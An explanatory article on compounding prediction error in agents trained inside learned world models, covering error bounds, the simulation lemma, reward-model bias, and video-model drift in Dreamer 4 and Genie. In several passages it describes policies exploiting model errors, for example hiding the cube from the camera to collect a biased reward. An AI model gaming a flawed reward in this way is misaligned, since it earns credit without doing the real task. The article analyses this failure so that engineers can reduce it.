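# Compounding error in agents trained inside learned world models

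## What does it mean to train an agent inside a learned world model?

A world model is a neural network that predicts what an environment will do next, given its recent past and an action. Engineers can train an agent in this network instead of the real environment, so a robot practises on predicted objects and a game-playing program practises in a predicted game. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) defines the method as training in which the step that updates the agent's behaviour does not use the real environment. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), notes that many researchers now use "world model" more loosely, for any general-purpose simulator that supports reasoning about "what if". The narrower sense, a learned network that predicts the results of actions, is the one that matters for training.

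No learned world model predicts perfectly, and over a long practice session it bases each prediction on the one before. Errors can therefore accumulate until the session no longer resembles what the real environment would do, and the agent may learn behavior that works only inside the model.

### A robot arm and a cube

Suppose a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and a camera has to pick up a wooden cube from a table. The state is everything about the scene that affects what happens next, including the angles of the joints, how far the gripper is open, and the cube's position, weight and slipperiness. The agent receives an observation, here the camera image, which shows only part of the state. It has to infer the rest from what it has seen so far. Ten times a second, the agent takes an action, here a small movement of the joints or the gripper. The part of the agent that chooses actions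 is the policy. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures success. The reward is 1 when the cube leaves the table, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step.

Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Early reward counts for more than late reward. A discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by the same factor for every step of delay, and the quantity to maximise is the return:

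J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a lift fifty steps away is worth 0.99⁵⁰ now, or about 0.61, and a lift ten steps away is worth about 0.90. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of steps ahead that rewards still matter. For the arm, it is 100 steps, or ten seconds. Dreamer 4, the game-playing agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), uses γ = 0.997, which gives about 333 steps.

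The value function is a learned estimate of the return from a given state if the policy carries on as it is. It spares the learner from waiting for the cube to rise before finding out whether an action helped. Suppose an action takes the arm from state s to state s′ and brings reward r. One common learning rule computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and makes the action more likely if δ is positive, less likely if it is negative. If closing the gripper takes the arm from a state of value 0.75 to one of value 0.90, then δ = 0 + 0.99 × 0.90 − 0.75, about 0.14, and the policy shifts towards closing the gripper there. The arithmetic is the same whether s′ came from the real table or from a world model's prediction. If the prediction was wrong, the policy shifts anyway.

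### The training loop

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, set out the loop in a general form, and later systems vary the parts.

Training starts with observations recorded from the real environment, along with the actions that led to them. These actions can be chosen in different ways. Ha and Schmidhuber let an agent act at random through 10,000 attempts at a simple video game. Hafner and colleagues used an existing dataset of play in Minecraft, a game of mining and building. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends a robotics framework that begins with a controller that already imitates human demonstrations, and records what that controller does. The controllers are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, built on models that process camera images and written instructions.

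The engineers then fit the world model to the recordings: given the past and an action, it learns to output what the recording shows next. They usually need a second network too. Inside the imagined environment there is no real table to settle whether the cube went up, so a reward model learns to score imagined states, for instance by judging whether a picture shows a cube in the air. (Ha and Schmidhuber could do without one, since their game rewarded survival and the world model itself predicted when the player died.)

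Practice starts when the world model receives a recorded moment, such as the open gripper ten centimetres above the cube. The policy picks an action, the world model predicts the outcome, and the policy picks its next action based on that prediction. This repeats for some number of steps, producing a sequence called an imagined rollout. The reward model scores the rollout, and the learning algorithm updates the policy using the rule above or a similar one. Zhou and colleagues, for example, generate a group of rollouts from the same starting moment and make the actions in the higher-scoring ones more likely.

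After enough imagined practice, the policy goes back to the real environment, either for good or to collect more data. Dreamer 4 learned from its fixed dataset alone. WoVR, the framework behind *WoVR+*, sends the improved policy back to the robot for a limited number of new attempts, refits the world model on old and new recordings together, and then freezes it for another round of imagined practice. Ha and Schmidhuber found that one pass was enough for their games. They expected harder tasks to need several, because an agent can reach some parts of a world only after it has learned how to get there.

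Engineers also use world models to generate a batch of training examples, or to compare candidate moves while a robot is acting. In *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) call the first use a data engine and distinguish it from training in imagination. In training in imagination, the generated data follow the current policy, and errors build up along the paths the policy takes.

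The cube example illustrates each kind of error. If the world model starts from a real state and predicts the cube a millimetre too far left, that is a one-step error. Each later prediction starts from the previous, already inaccurate one, and the resulting growth in error over the rollout is compounding error. Distribution shift occurs when the policy tries to grip the cube by a corner, which no recorded attempt did, so the model has to extrapolate. A hallucination is an imagined outcome that looks plausible but that the real environment would not produce, such as the cube rising after the fingers close beside it. If the policy learns to close its fingers beside the cube because this earns imagined reward, while the real cube stays on the table, that is model exploitation. The reward model can also fail independently, for example by scoring a cube hidden behind the fingers as lifted, so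 Timor and colleagues treat it as a separate source of error that needs its own share of the data.

### Why not use the real environment?

Robots are trained inside world models mainly because real attempts are hard to collect in large numbers. The more stable reinforcement-learning methods need a constant supply of fresh attempts from many copies of the environment at once, which Zhou and colleagues call impractical on real hardware. Somebody also has to put the cube back after each real attempt. An imagined rollout resets by loading a recorded moment, and engineers can load the same moment a hundred times or begin halfway through the task, with the fingers already touching the cube. Safety is another reason. Hafner and colleagues point out that letting a half-trained agent act in the physical world is often unsafe, as well as slow.

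Hand-written physics simulators offer most of these advantages, and roboticists use them widely, but Zhou and colleagues consider it still very hard to match them to real dynamics. A learned world model takes its dynamics from recordings of the robot itself, so its quality is limited by how broad those recordings are.

### From Dyna to generated worlds

The idea goes back to Dyna, a design Richard Sutton presented in 1990 in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. A Dyna agent learns a model as it acts. It alternates real experience with what Sutton called hypothetical experience, drawn from the model, and applies the same learning rule to both. Sutton tested this in a maze on a six-by-nine grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal. He compared agents that took 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, averaging over 100 runs. The agent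 that took 100 was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip. The agent that took none improved far more slowly, because each early trip taught it only one more step of the route, working back from the goal.

Dyna's hypothetical experiences were typically a single step long. The agent picked a state, imagined one action, learned from the result and picked another state. A wrong prediction could introduce an error into the value function, but the next prediction did not start from it, so prediction errors rarely compounded. The maze was small enough for the model to be a table with an entry for every square and action. Sutton listed this as a limitation of his results, but not of Dyna's design.

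Jürgen Schmidhuber was working in the same period on controllers paired with recurrent neural networks that predicted the controllers' future inputs. In 2018 he and David Ha revived the approach with modern networks. They trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a scenario from the video game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs. In the real game, the controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed for the task to count as solved. Model-based policy optimisation, a method from 2019, used short imagined rollouts from several models at once. The Dreamer agents followed, and Dreamer 4 became the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the game.

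Video generators have become a second kind of world model. Google DeepMind's Genie series generates explorable worlds on request. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the newest version in October 2026, and The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that DeepMind sees such worlds as possible training grounds for its game-playing agent SIMA. About a week later, *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) presented NVIDIA's open models for interactive simulation.

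### Compact states and generated video

The Dreamer agents use the first of the two kinds of world model, the compact latent model. An encoder compresses each observation into a short code, the latent state, and the world model predicts the next code from the current one and the action. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model used 64 numbers per frame. The policy, reward model and value function all work from the model's internal representation, so rollouts take little compute because training doesn't require generating images. A good code for the arm would keep the cube's position and drop the grain of the wood, but training does not guarantee this. The Doom model failed to keep track of the number of monsters, although the controller still worked. Latent predictions are also hard to check by eye.

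Genie and the robot video models generate the frames themselves. Genie 3 turned a text prompt into a scene that a user could walk through at 24 frames per second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). It simulated the consequences of an agent's actions without any information about the agent's goal, so the reward has to come from a separate source. In robotics, a VLA policy takes camera images as input, so a model that replaces the real workspace must generate them. Zhou and colleagues start from a general video generator and steer it by drawing the commanded gripper position into each camera view. Their system then predicts what the head and wrist cameras would show and updates the arm's joint readings to match. Models that predict compressed codes and models that generate frames overlap, since Dreamer 4 can decode its codes into playable video and many video generators compute in compressed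 codes before producing a frame. For training, the more useful distinction is whether the policy learns from the codes or from the frames.

### Four kinds of feedback

Systems of either kind can feed on their own output in four ways:

1. The world model reads its own predictions within a rollout. The second imagined frame of the cube depends on the first, the third on the second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter observe that inaccuracies tend to accumulate when a model generates a world in this manner. No network learns anything from this feedback by itself, and a new rollout can start from a clean recording.

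2. The policy learns from imagined rollouts. Here the world model's errors can leave a lasting mark, in the policy's habits. The world model stays as it was.

3. The improved policy chooses which real data the system records next. The real table still decides whether the cube goes up, but the policy decides which grips anyone gets to see. This can repair a model or leave it ignorant. In another of Sutton's experiments, three Dyna agents had learned a long route through a maze when, after 3,000 steps, he opened a shortcut. Two kept to the long route, presumably because they seldom went where they could have learned better. The third received a bonus for actions it had not tried lately, and it found the shortcut.

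4. Engineers retrain the world model on generated data, whether its own or an earlier model's. Imagined lifts of the cube then stand in the training set as if a camera had recorded them.

Only retraining the world model on generated data has the form of model collapse. In model collapse, successive generative models learn from their predecessors' output and lose first rare cases, then accuracy.

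## How does a small prediction error grow over an imagined rollout?

A world model that misplaces a cube by a millimetre in one step may misplace it by a metre after fifty steps, or by only a few millimetres. The later error depends on both the one-step error and how the dynamics change a small difference between two states. Some environments shrink the difference, some preserve it and some magnify it.

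### Adding up the errors

Start the real arm and the world model from the same state and give both the same actions. After k steps the real state is s, the imagined state is ŝ, and the distance between them is eₖ. Two things happen on the next step. The model makes a fresh mistake, because even from ŝ it does not predict quite what the real environment would do from ŝ. Call the largest such mistake ε. The old gap also changes size, since the real environment would take s and ŝ to two different places. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states that receive the same action. Together these give

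eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε

The rollout begins with no gap, so the error is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. After H steps it is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

or simply εH when L is exactly 1. Mathematicians call L the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same bound for environments with random outcomes. They also showed that L can be the environment's constant or the model's, whichever is smaller. In the simplest case, deterministic and linear dynamics, the error can reach the bound exactly.

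Measure distance in units of ten centimetres, so that ε = 0.01 is the millimetre in the cube example. The bound then comes to:

| | After 15 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.8 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| L = 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| L = 1.2 | 0.72 | 455 |

At ten steps per second, the error in the last row can reach 7 centimetres after 1.5 seconds and about 45 metres after 5 seconds.

Different moments of the same task can belong to different rows. When two fingers close around a cube, they push it towards the middle of the grip, so two slightly different starting positions end up almost the same. These dynamics are contracting (L below 1), so each old error shrinks at every step and the total can never exceed ε/(1 − L), which is half a centimetre here. Carrying the cube through the air leaves a difference about the same size (L = 1). If the cube sits half over the edge of the table, a difference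 of a millimetre determines whether it falls (L above 1). *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that L above 1 is the normal case in contact-rich manipulation, where a robot pushes, grips and slides things.

### Why real errors level off

Real error curves flatten even when L is above 1, because the quantities being predicted are bounded. A cube on a metre-wide table won't end up 45 metres from its predicted position, joints turn only so far, and pixels range only from black to white. Once the imagined scene has lost all connection with the real one, the error is roughly the distance between two unrelated scenes and further steps don't increase it, but by then the rollout is useless as a prediction.

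Some network designs also limit the growth. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal activity and so caps how far the predicted state can move in one step. The predicted state can then drift at most in proportion to the number of steps, rather than exponentially.

The bound can also be pessimistic because it assumes that every new error pushes in the same direction as the old ones. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) notes that a bound that allows for no cancellation can be conservative. If the errors at L = 1 were independent and pointed in random directions, they would typically add up to about ε√H, which after 15 steps is 0.04 instead of 0.15. If the model is consistently biased, for example because it always underestimates friction, its errors don't cancel in this way.

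Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how prediction error changes over a rollout. They built an artificial system with three state variables and a parameter, ρ, that sets whether disturbances die out (below 1) or grow (above 1). They trained neural networks to predict one step, then ran the predictions forward. In the stable systems, the error soon reached a steady value instead of multiplying. Accuracy fell quickly as ρ approached 1, and above 1 the predictions diverged too fast to plot. They repeated the test on a simulated drone, a reaching arm and a cart balancing a pole, and the error curves differed widely in size and shape. The system being modelled affected the error more than their choices about the network did.

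In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, Bhand and Joshi (2026) measured how differences between states grow in latent models. They took pairs of encoded states, rolled both forward 20 steps, and divided the final distance between them by the starting distance. For a model of drifting handwritten digits, the 95th percentile of this ratio was 4.96. Adding a training term that penalised differences between the model's predictions up to 20 steps ahead and the encodings of the real frames lowered it to 1.01 and halved the 20-step prediction error. The ratio fell less in models that included actions. It dropped from 2.51 to 1.74 on a swinging pendulum and stayed near 3 on the cart and pole, although the prediction error there also fell.

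A ratio of 5 over 20 steps is about 8 per cent growth per step. At L = 1.2, the worst row of the table, the ratio would be 38, so these models amplify differences much more slowly than that. But Bhand and Joshi picked pairs of states at random. Two states that start far apart have less room to separate, so a tiny error may grow faster than this ratio implies.

### When the model leaves its training data

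The calculation so far uses one ε for every step. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) states that this requires the one-step error to stay below ε at all the states and actions the rollouts visit, including the imagined ones. However, engineers measure one-step error on recorded states. By the tenth step, the model may be predicting from a scene it generated itself, such as one with the cube sunk slightly into the table, that appears in no recording. The error there can be far larger than the measured one. This is distribution shift, the second cause of growth, and the first cause makes it worse.

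A small change to the recursion shows the effect. Suppose the one-step error rises in proportion to the gap, so that it is ε + κe when the imagined state is a distance e from the real one. Then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ (L + κ)·eₖ + ε

and the shift acts exactly like a larger L. With κ = 0.2, an environment that merely carries errors along (L = 1) moves to the bottom row of the table.

Letting L be the learned model's constant instead of the environment's avoids this problem in theory, because the proof then needs ε only at states the real environment visits. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) takes this approach. But L may then be large, since fitting a network to recordings does little to limit how sharply its output changes between the recorded data points.

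Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, thinks the usual explanation overemphasizes accumulation. He points out that, in theory, learning through a model accumulates error no faster than learning without one, and sometimes more slowly. He suspects the problem lies in the one-step error itself. Engineers commonly train a model to output a single next state close to the recorded one, but a close prediction can still show something impossible. He cites a 2017 work by Erik Talvitie in which models of raw pixels easily generated configurations that the real system could never produce, and errors often accumulated badly afterwards.

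Jiang's note also quantifies how much coverage the recordings need. If the policy takes each action in each state at most ten times as often as the recordings do, the model's average error along the policy's path is at most ten times its average error on the recordings. No such factor exists for the corner grip that nobody recorded, so a low error on the recordings doesn't limit the model's error on that grip.

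Both causes depend on the model using its own output as input. *Advantage-Guided Diffusion for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines all the steps of a short segment together, so it doesn't have to finish one step in the segment before starting the next. *Beyond Myopic World Models* directly predicts the state many steps ahead. Its comparison favours the direct method when L is 1 or more, provided the direct prediction is accurate enough, but when the dynamics contract, experiments are needed to determine which method is better. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that several remedies help but none eliminates the problem.

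### From wrong states to lost return

Training cares about return, and a wrong state costs return only if it leads to wrong rewards. The basic result here is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It takes one policy and runs it in two environments, the real one and the model. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each state, the two sets of probabilities for the next state differ by at most ε_T, counted as the sum of the absolute differences, and the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R. The policy's value in the two environments then differs by at most

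ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Transition error is multiplied by the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) twice, and reward error only once, because a wrong transition can affect every later step while a wrong reward affects only the step where it occurs.

The formula soon stops being informative as the horizon grows. If γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.02, meaning the model puts 1 per cent of the probability in the wrong place at each step, the bound on the value error is 99, and the highest possible value is 100. With Dreamer 4's γ of 0.997 and the same ε_T, the bound is about 1,108, and the highest possible value is 333.

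Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found where the excess comes from. The standard proof lets the model misplace another ε_T of probability at every step without end, and that soon adds up to more than all the probability there is. They tracked the overlap instead, the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ remains. In the example that is 37 per cent after 100 steps. The overlap shrinks towards zero and can't go below it, so the drift saturates, much as the cube's position does. The value error is then at most

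1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For γ = 0.99 the new bound is about 50 out of 100, and for Dreamer 4's discount about 256 out of 333.

No tighter general bound exists, because Lobel and Parr constructed an example that reaches this one. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the model, at each step it has probability ε_T/2 of moving permanently to a state with no reward. This has the same effect as additional discounting. If the probability is 1 per cent, an agent whose effective horizon should be 100 steps learns as if it were about 50.

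The bound compares one policy in two environments, but training picks the policy that does best in the model. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy can fall short of the best policy in the real environment by at most twice the bound. The best policy may look worse in the model than it really is by the full bound, and the chosen policy may look better than it really is by the same amount. In the example, twice the bound of 50 is 100, the entire scale. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses the tight bound to derive a safe horizon for planning.

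The simulation lemma has a blind spot for robots. It counts probabilities and takes no account of distance. If the real cube certainly lands at one spot and the model predicts a spot a millimetre away, the two predictions have no overlap at all, and the lemma treats the model as completely wrong. Asadi and colleagues therefore measured error with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one prediction into the other. For the misplaced cube this is one millimetre. If the reward also changes smoothly, by at most L_r per unit of distance, their bound on the value error is

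γL_r·ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

Errors grow by a factor of L per step, while the weight of each later reward shrinks by a factor of γ, so the weighted error changes by a factor of γL per step. If γL is 1 or more, the sum of these weighted errors has no limit.

### Separating the dynamics from the reward model

Asadi and colleagues assumed that the true reward was available. Timor and colleagues extended the argument to a learned reward model and a policy that reacts to the imagined states. The policy's reaction matters because a displaced cube makes the arm move differently. Let L_π be the most that the policy's action can change per unit of change in the state. A gap e between the real and imagined states then produces a gap of up to L_π·e between the actions, the dynamics act on both, and the growth factor per step becomes L_f(1 + L_π), where L_f is the constant of the dynamics. Their first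 lemma bounds the difference between the policy's real and imagined return by

ε_rew/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)))

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the worst one-step errors of the reward model and the world model. With γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.25, the reward error has a coefficient of 10, whatever the dynamics are like. The dynamics error has a coefficient of 112.5 when L_f = 0.8 and about 20.5 when L_f = 0.4. At L_f = 0.8 the dynamics alone would shrink errors, but the policy's reactions raise the growth factor to exactly 1. At L_f = 0.9 the condition γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1 fails and the lemma gives no bound. Timor and colleagues leave that case open.

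This case is not rare. At Dreamer 4's discount, the growth factor would have to stay below 1.003 to avoid it. Bhand and Joshi measured a ratio of 1.74 over 20 steps for their pendulum model after the extra training, which implies growth of nearly 3 per cent per step.

Timor and colleagues tested how close the bound is to the actual difference in return when the condition holds. They built 525 test cases, 150 of them synthetic and 375 from a standard family of control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards, and disturbed the dynamics and rewards by known amounts. The bound held in every case, as its proof guarantees. The median ratio of the bound to the actual difference was about 65 overall, 29 for the control problems and 286 for the synthetic cases. In a few cases the actual difference was within 0.1% of the bound, so dividing the bound by 65 would make it fail in those cases.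 All the test environments were deterministic.

The two kinds of error may also respond differently to data. In one synthetic environment, ten times as much data cut the reward model's squared error by about 89 per cent and the world model's by only 22 per cent. Timor and colleagues observe that a reward is a single number, while a next state has many. If the reward error generally fell faster, the dynamics error would have the larger coefficient and also be harder to reduce. But in 30 of their linear control problems both errors fell at nearly the same rate, so the gap depends on the problem.

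They also derived a formula for dividing a data budget between the dynamics model and the reward model. With worst-case constants, it overstated the right ratio of dynamics samples to reward samples by a factor of nearly 2,000 in the median control problem. When they instead used the value function's actual sensitivities in two nonlinear test families, the formula was typically within about 6 per cent of the right ratio. Measuring those sensitivities means evaluating the policy under deliberately perturbed models, which they concede may be impractical at scale.

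### Noise and bias in the reward model

The lemma treats all reward errors of a given size alike, but whether they are random matters a great deal for learning. Timor and colleagues studied this for REINFORCE, a basic rule that makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. They added new random noise, with an average of zero, to the reward at every step. The noise did not change the average policy update. It made individual updates more variable, but the extra variance is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts.

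Suppose a reward model scores each attempt at the cube with a random error of typical size 0.5. Averaged over 100 attempts, the error is about 0.05, and over 10,000 it is about 0.005. Now suppose the model instead wrongly awards 0.3 whenever the fingers hide the cube from the camera. After 10,000 attempts, the average award for hiding the cube is still 0.3, and the policy has learned to hide it. Timor and colleagues prove that, in general, a systematic bias shifts the average update by an amount that more rollouts do not reduce.

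The shift depends on how the total bias varies with the policy's behaviour. In rollouts of fixed length, a bonus of the same size at every step does no harm because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. The cube task is different because a lift ends the attempt and stops the bonus. With γ = 0.99 and a constant error of 0.02 per step, never touching the cube has a predicted return of 2, while lifting it immediately has a predicted return of 1.02.

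A trained reward model with fixed weights usually gives the same image the same score every time. Its errors are then determined by the image, so they count as bias in the sense of the proof, even if they look random. The result about noise fits human ratings better, since two people may disagree about the same attempt. It implies that, on a fixed budget, better ratings are worth buying if doubling the price per rating cuts the noise variance by more than half. Otherwise, it is better to buy more of the cheaper ratings. Both results assume rollouts from the true dynamics, so neither covers a reward model that scores hallucinated scenes.

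### Using the bounds in practice

An engineer cannot use any of these formulas to find a safe rollout length. L is a worst case over all pairs of states, including pairs the arm never comes near, and nobody knows its value for a complicated robot. The smoothness assumptions also fail in ordinary tasks. A reward that jumps from 0 to 1 when the cube leaves the table has no finite L_r, so the lemma of Timor and colleagues does not strictly apply to the cube task.

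The formulas are more useful for deciding what to work on. In them, lowering the one-step error reduces the accumulated error in direct proportion, while lowering the growth factor helps more the longer the rollout is. Error also grows less under policies that do not overreact to small changes in what they observe. Shorter rollouts add fewer terms to the sum, which is the reasoning behind short branched rollouts.

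However, lowering the growth factor can raise the model's one-step error, because a model that shrinks every difference can't represent a cube tipping off an edge. Asadi and colleagues capped the Lipschitz constant of their networks, and Bhand and Joshi report that an intermediate cap gave the best returns on the cart-pole and pendulum tasks. Bhand and Joshi do not claim that contraction improves planning, and their own pendulum test suggested that it makes planning worse.

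The size of the error has to be measured. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which models drone flight, compares two predictions for the same moment. One comes from a rollout that has run on its own output since the start, and the other comes from a model that received the real state at every step. Dividing the rollout's error by the second prediction's error gives a compounding ratio, which separates the error added by feeding predictions back from the difficulty of predicting that moment. The ratio can fall below 1 early in a rollout, so its long-run trend is more informative. These measurements cover only the actions in the recordings used to make them. If training changes the policy so that a robot arm tries other grips, for example, engineers need new real data to measure the model's error on those grips.

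## Why do video world models such as Genie drift, and can agents be trained in them?

A video world model shows the cube's position only as part of a picture. The bounds on compounding error assume that a state contains everything that affects what happens next, but a few seconds of video often leaves some of it out. For example, the cube may be inside a drawer or behind the gripper. Video models therefore have compounding error and also some failures that the bounds don't cover.

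### How a diffusion network generates the next frame

Genie 2, Dreamer 4 and many other video world models generate frames with a diffusion network, which learns to remove noise. During training, the program takes a recorded frame x₁, mixes it with random noise x₀ and gives the network the mixture

x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁

The signal level τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean frame). In the common variant that Hafner and colleagues started from, the network learns to predict the velocity v = x₁ − x₀, which points from the noise to the clean frame. To generate a frame, the program starts from noise and moves step by step along the predicted velocity. For a pixel with a noise value of 0.2 and a clean value of 0.8, the velocity is 0.6, and four equal steps take it through 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65 to 0.80.

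The network also receives the recent frames and actions, which determine which clean frames are likely. Suppose the cube is balanced on the edge of the table and may fall or stay. A network that predicted the frame in one step would minimise its expected squared error by averaging the two outcomes, which would show a faint cube in both places. A diffusion network's first estimate is close to this average because its input is mostly noise. As the noise recedes, one outcome starts to show more strongly, and later steps build on it until the frame is sharp and shows only that outcome. The program then adds the frame to the history, reads the next action and starts again from new noise.

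Typical diffusion models need 64 or more steps per picture, which is too many for a model that has to produce 20 frames a second, so Dreamer 4 uses four. Its network receives the step size as an input and learns to cover the same distance in one long step as in two steps half as long. The network also works on compressed frames. An encoder reduces the 691,200 colour values of a 640 × 360 image to 8,192 numbers.

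### Why the generated world drifts

Part of the drift comes from distribution shift. A few steps into a rollout, the network is predicting mostly from its own output. That output has blemishes, such as soft edges or speckle, that are absent from the recordings it was trained on, so the next frame tends to be a little worse. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024) reports that the longer Genie 2 had to keep a world going, the softer the image became and the more artifacts appeared.

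Limited memory is a separate problem. A video model predicts only from the frames in its context, the stretch of history it receives as input. If the arm shuts the cube in a drawer and works elsewhere until the last frame with the cube has left the context, the model can only fill the drawer with what drawers in the recordings usually hold. That may be a good prediction from the frames it has and still contradict what happened earlier in the rollout. The error appears all at once when the drawer opens, and making each step more accurate does not prevent it.

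In 2024, Decart and Etched's Minecraft model Oasis had a context of 1.6 seconds. Willison (2024) noticed that when a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, Oasis replaced the surroundings with a new world. Dreamer 4's context is 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds.

The model's predictions can also depend too little on the action, because in recordings the past frames are often enough to predict what comes next. Someone who has placed three planks in a row usually places a fourth, so a network can predict the fourth plank quite well without using the player's button presses. This does little harm on recordings of similar play, but it matters a great deal when a policy does something else, such as stopping after three. Hafner and colleagues found that Lucid, another Minecraft model, ignored some interactions with objects altogether.

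Hafner and colleagues took two precautions against such shortcuts in Dreamer 4. The network that predicts frames also contains the policy, which needs the current task as an input. If the frame predictor also received the task, it could learn that a player whose task is to chop a tree soon has wood, whatever the player does. They therefore let the task influence the predicted future only through the player's actions. They also did not train the frame predictor on a set of clips they had selected for showing a player succeed at something, because those clips would have made its predictions too optimistic.

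A model needs few recorded actions to learn what the controls do. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, giving the actions for only some of it. They compared the generated frames with the real continuation, on a scale where a model trained without actions scores 0 per cent and one trained with all of them scores 100. With actions for 10 hours of video, the model scored 53 per cent on pixel accuracy and 75 per cent on visual structure. With 100 hours, it scored 85 and 100. Another version was given actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape of forests and deserts. Its training videos of the Nether and the End, which look quite different, had no actions. In those regions it scored 76 per cent on pixel accuracy and 80 per cent on visual structure.

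This is encouraging for learning from web videos, which lack recorded actions. But the comparison covered only 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds of play, and an average over pixels is a poor measure of whether a block broke at the right moment.

### Blurred frames and clean mistakes

Drift that blurs the picture is less dangerous than drift that produces a sharp picture of the wrong outcome, because blur is easier to catch. An engineer watching the rollout can see it and stop the rollout before the picture becomes unusable. But when the world model hallucinates a lift that looks as crisp as a real one, the reward model is likely to score it as a success.

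Oasis made mistakes of this kind. When a person tried to build something in its large version, the model added big structures after the first few blocks, which Hafner and colleagues call "autocompletion". Structures are common in Minecraft, so the images may still look normal. But an agent rewarded for finishing a wall could learn in such a world to place three blocks and wait for the rest to appear.

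Better image quality doesn't fix this and may hide it. A diffusion network produces a sharp frame whichever outcome it generates, so a sharp frame isn't evidence that the action would really have had the effect shown. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* similarly points out that a model can show a ball rolling down a hill convincingly without capturing the physics.

### Training on noisy histories

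The standard remedy for blemished frames is to make the training histories imperfect too. Diffusion forcing, which Boyuan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each frame in a training clip its own signal level. One frame may be almost clean, the next half noise and the one after that nearly all noise. The network has to restore every frame using the others before it, so it learns to predict from histories of varying quality. In the recursion eₖ₊₁ ≤ (L + κ)·eₖ + ε, where κ measured the extra error that unfamiliar inputs cause, this training should lower κ. (Another remedy is to train the model on its own rollouts.)

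When Dreamer 4 generates a world, it adds a little noise to the past frames before the network reads them. This makes a generated frame with faint speckle look much like the noisy recorded frames the network was trained on. The noise covers only faint errors. A cube two centimetres out of place changes a whole patch of the image, so the error remains visible and the network will treat the wrong position as the true one.

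Hafner and colleagues also changed what the network predicts. The velocity x₁ − x₀ contains noise that varies randomly from pixel to pixel, so a network that predicts velocity has to produce equally irregular output. They argue that this leaves subtle errors in fine detail, which are harmless in a single image or a clip generated as one block but can accumulate when each frame is used to generate the next. Dreamer 4's network predicts the clean frame instead. The program can still calculate a velocity for the next step by dividing the difference between the predicted frame and the current mixture by 1 − τ.

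It then matters whether training measures the error on the velocity or on the clean frame. For the same estimate, the two are related by

(error in velocity)² = (error in clean frame)² / (1 − τ)²

At τ = 0.5, the squared velocity error is 4 times the squared clean-frame error, and at τ = 0.9 it is 100 times. Training on squared velocity error therefore emphasizes removing the last traces of noise. Computing the error on the clean frame removes that emphasis. Hafner and colleagues then added a milder weight, which rises from 0.1 for pure noise to 1 for a clean frame, because the network can learn little from inputs that are nearly all noise.

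### How much each change helped

To measure the effect of these choices, Hafner and colleagues started from a plain diffusion-forcing model and added one change after another. They trained each version for 48 hours and had it generate 1,024 videos of 384 frames, about 20 seconds each, with no recorded frames to start from. A fixed policy that imitates human players chose the actions. They scored the videos by Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which uses a separate network to extract features from generated and real clips and compares the statistics of those features. A lower FVD is better because it means the two sets of features are more alike.

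| Version (each row adds to the one above) | Frames per second | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion forcing, 64 steps per frame | 0.8 | 306 |
| 4 steps per frame | 9.1 | 875 |
| Network learns to take long steps | 9.1 | 329 |
| Network outputs the clean frame | 9.1 | 326 |
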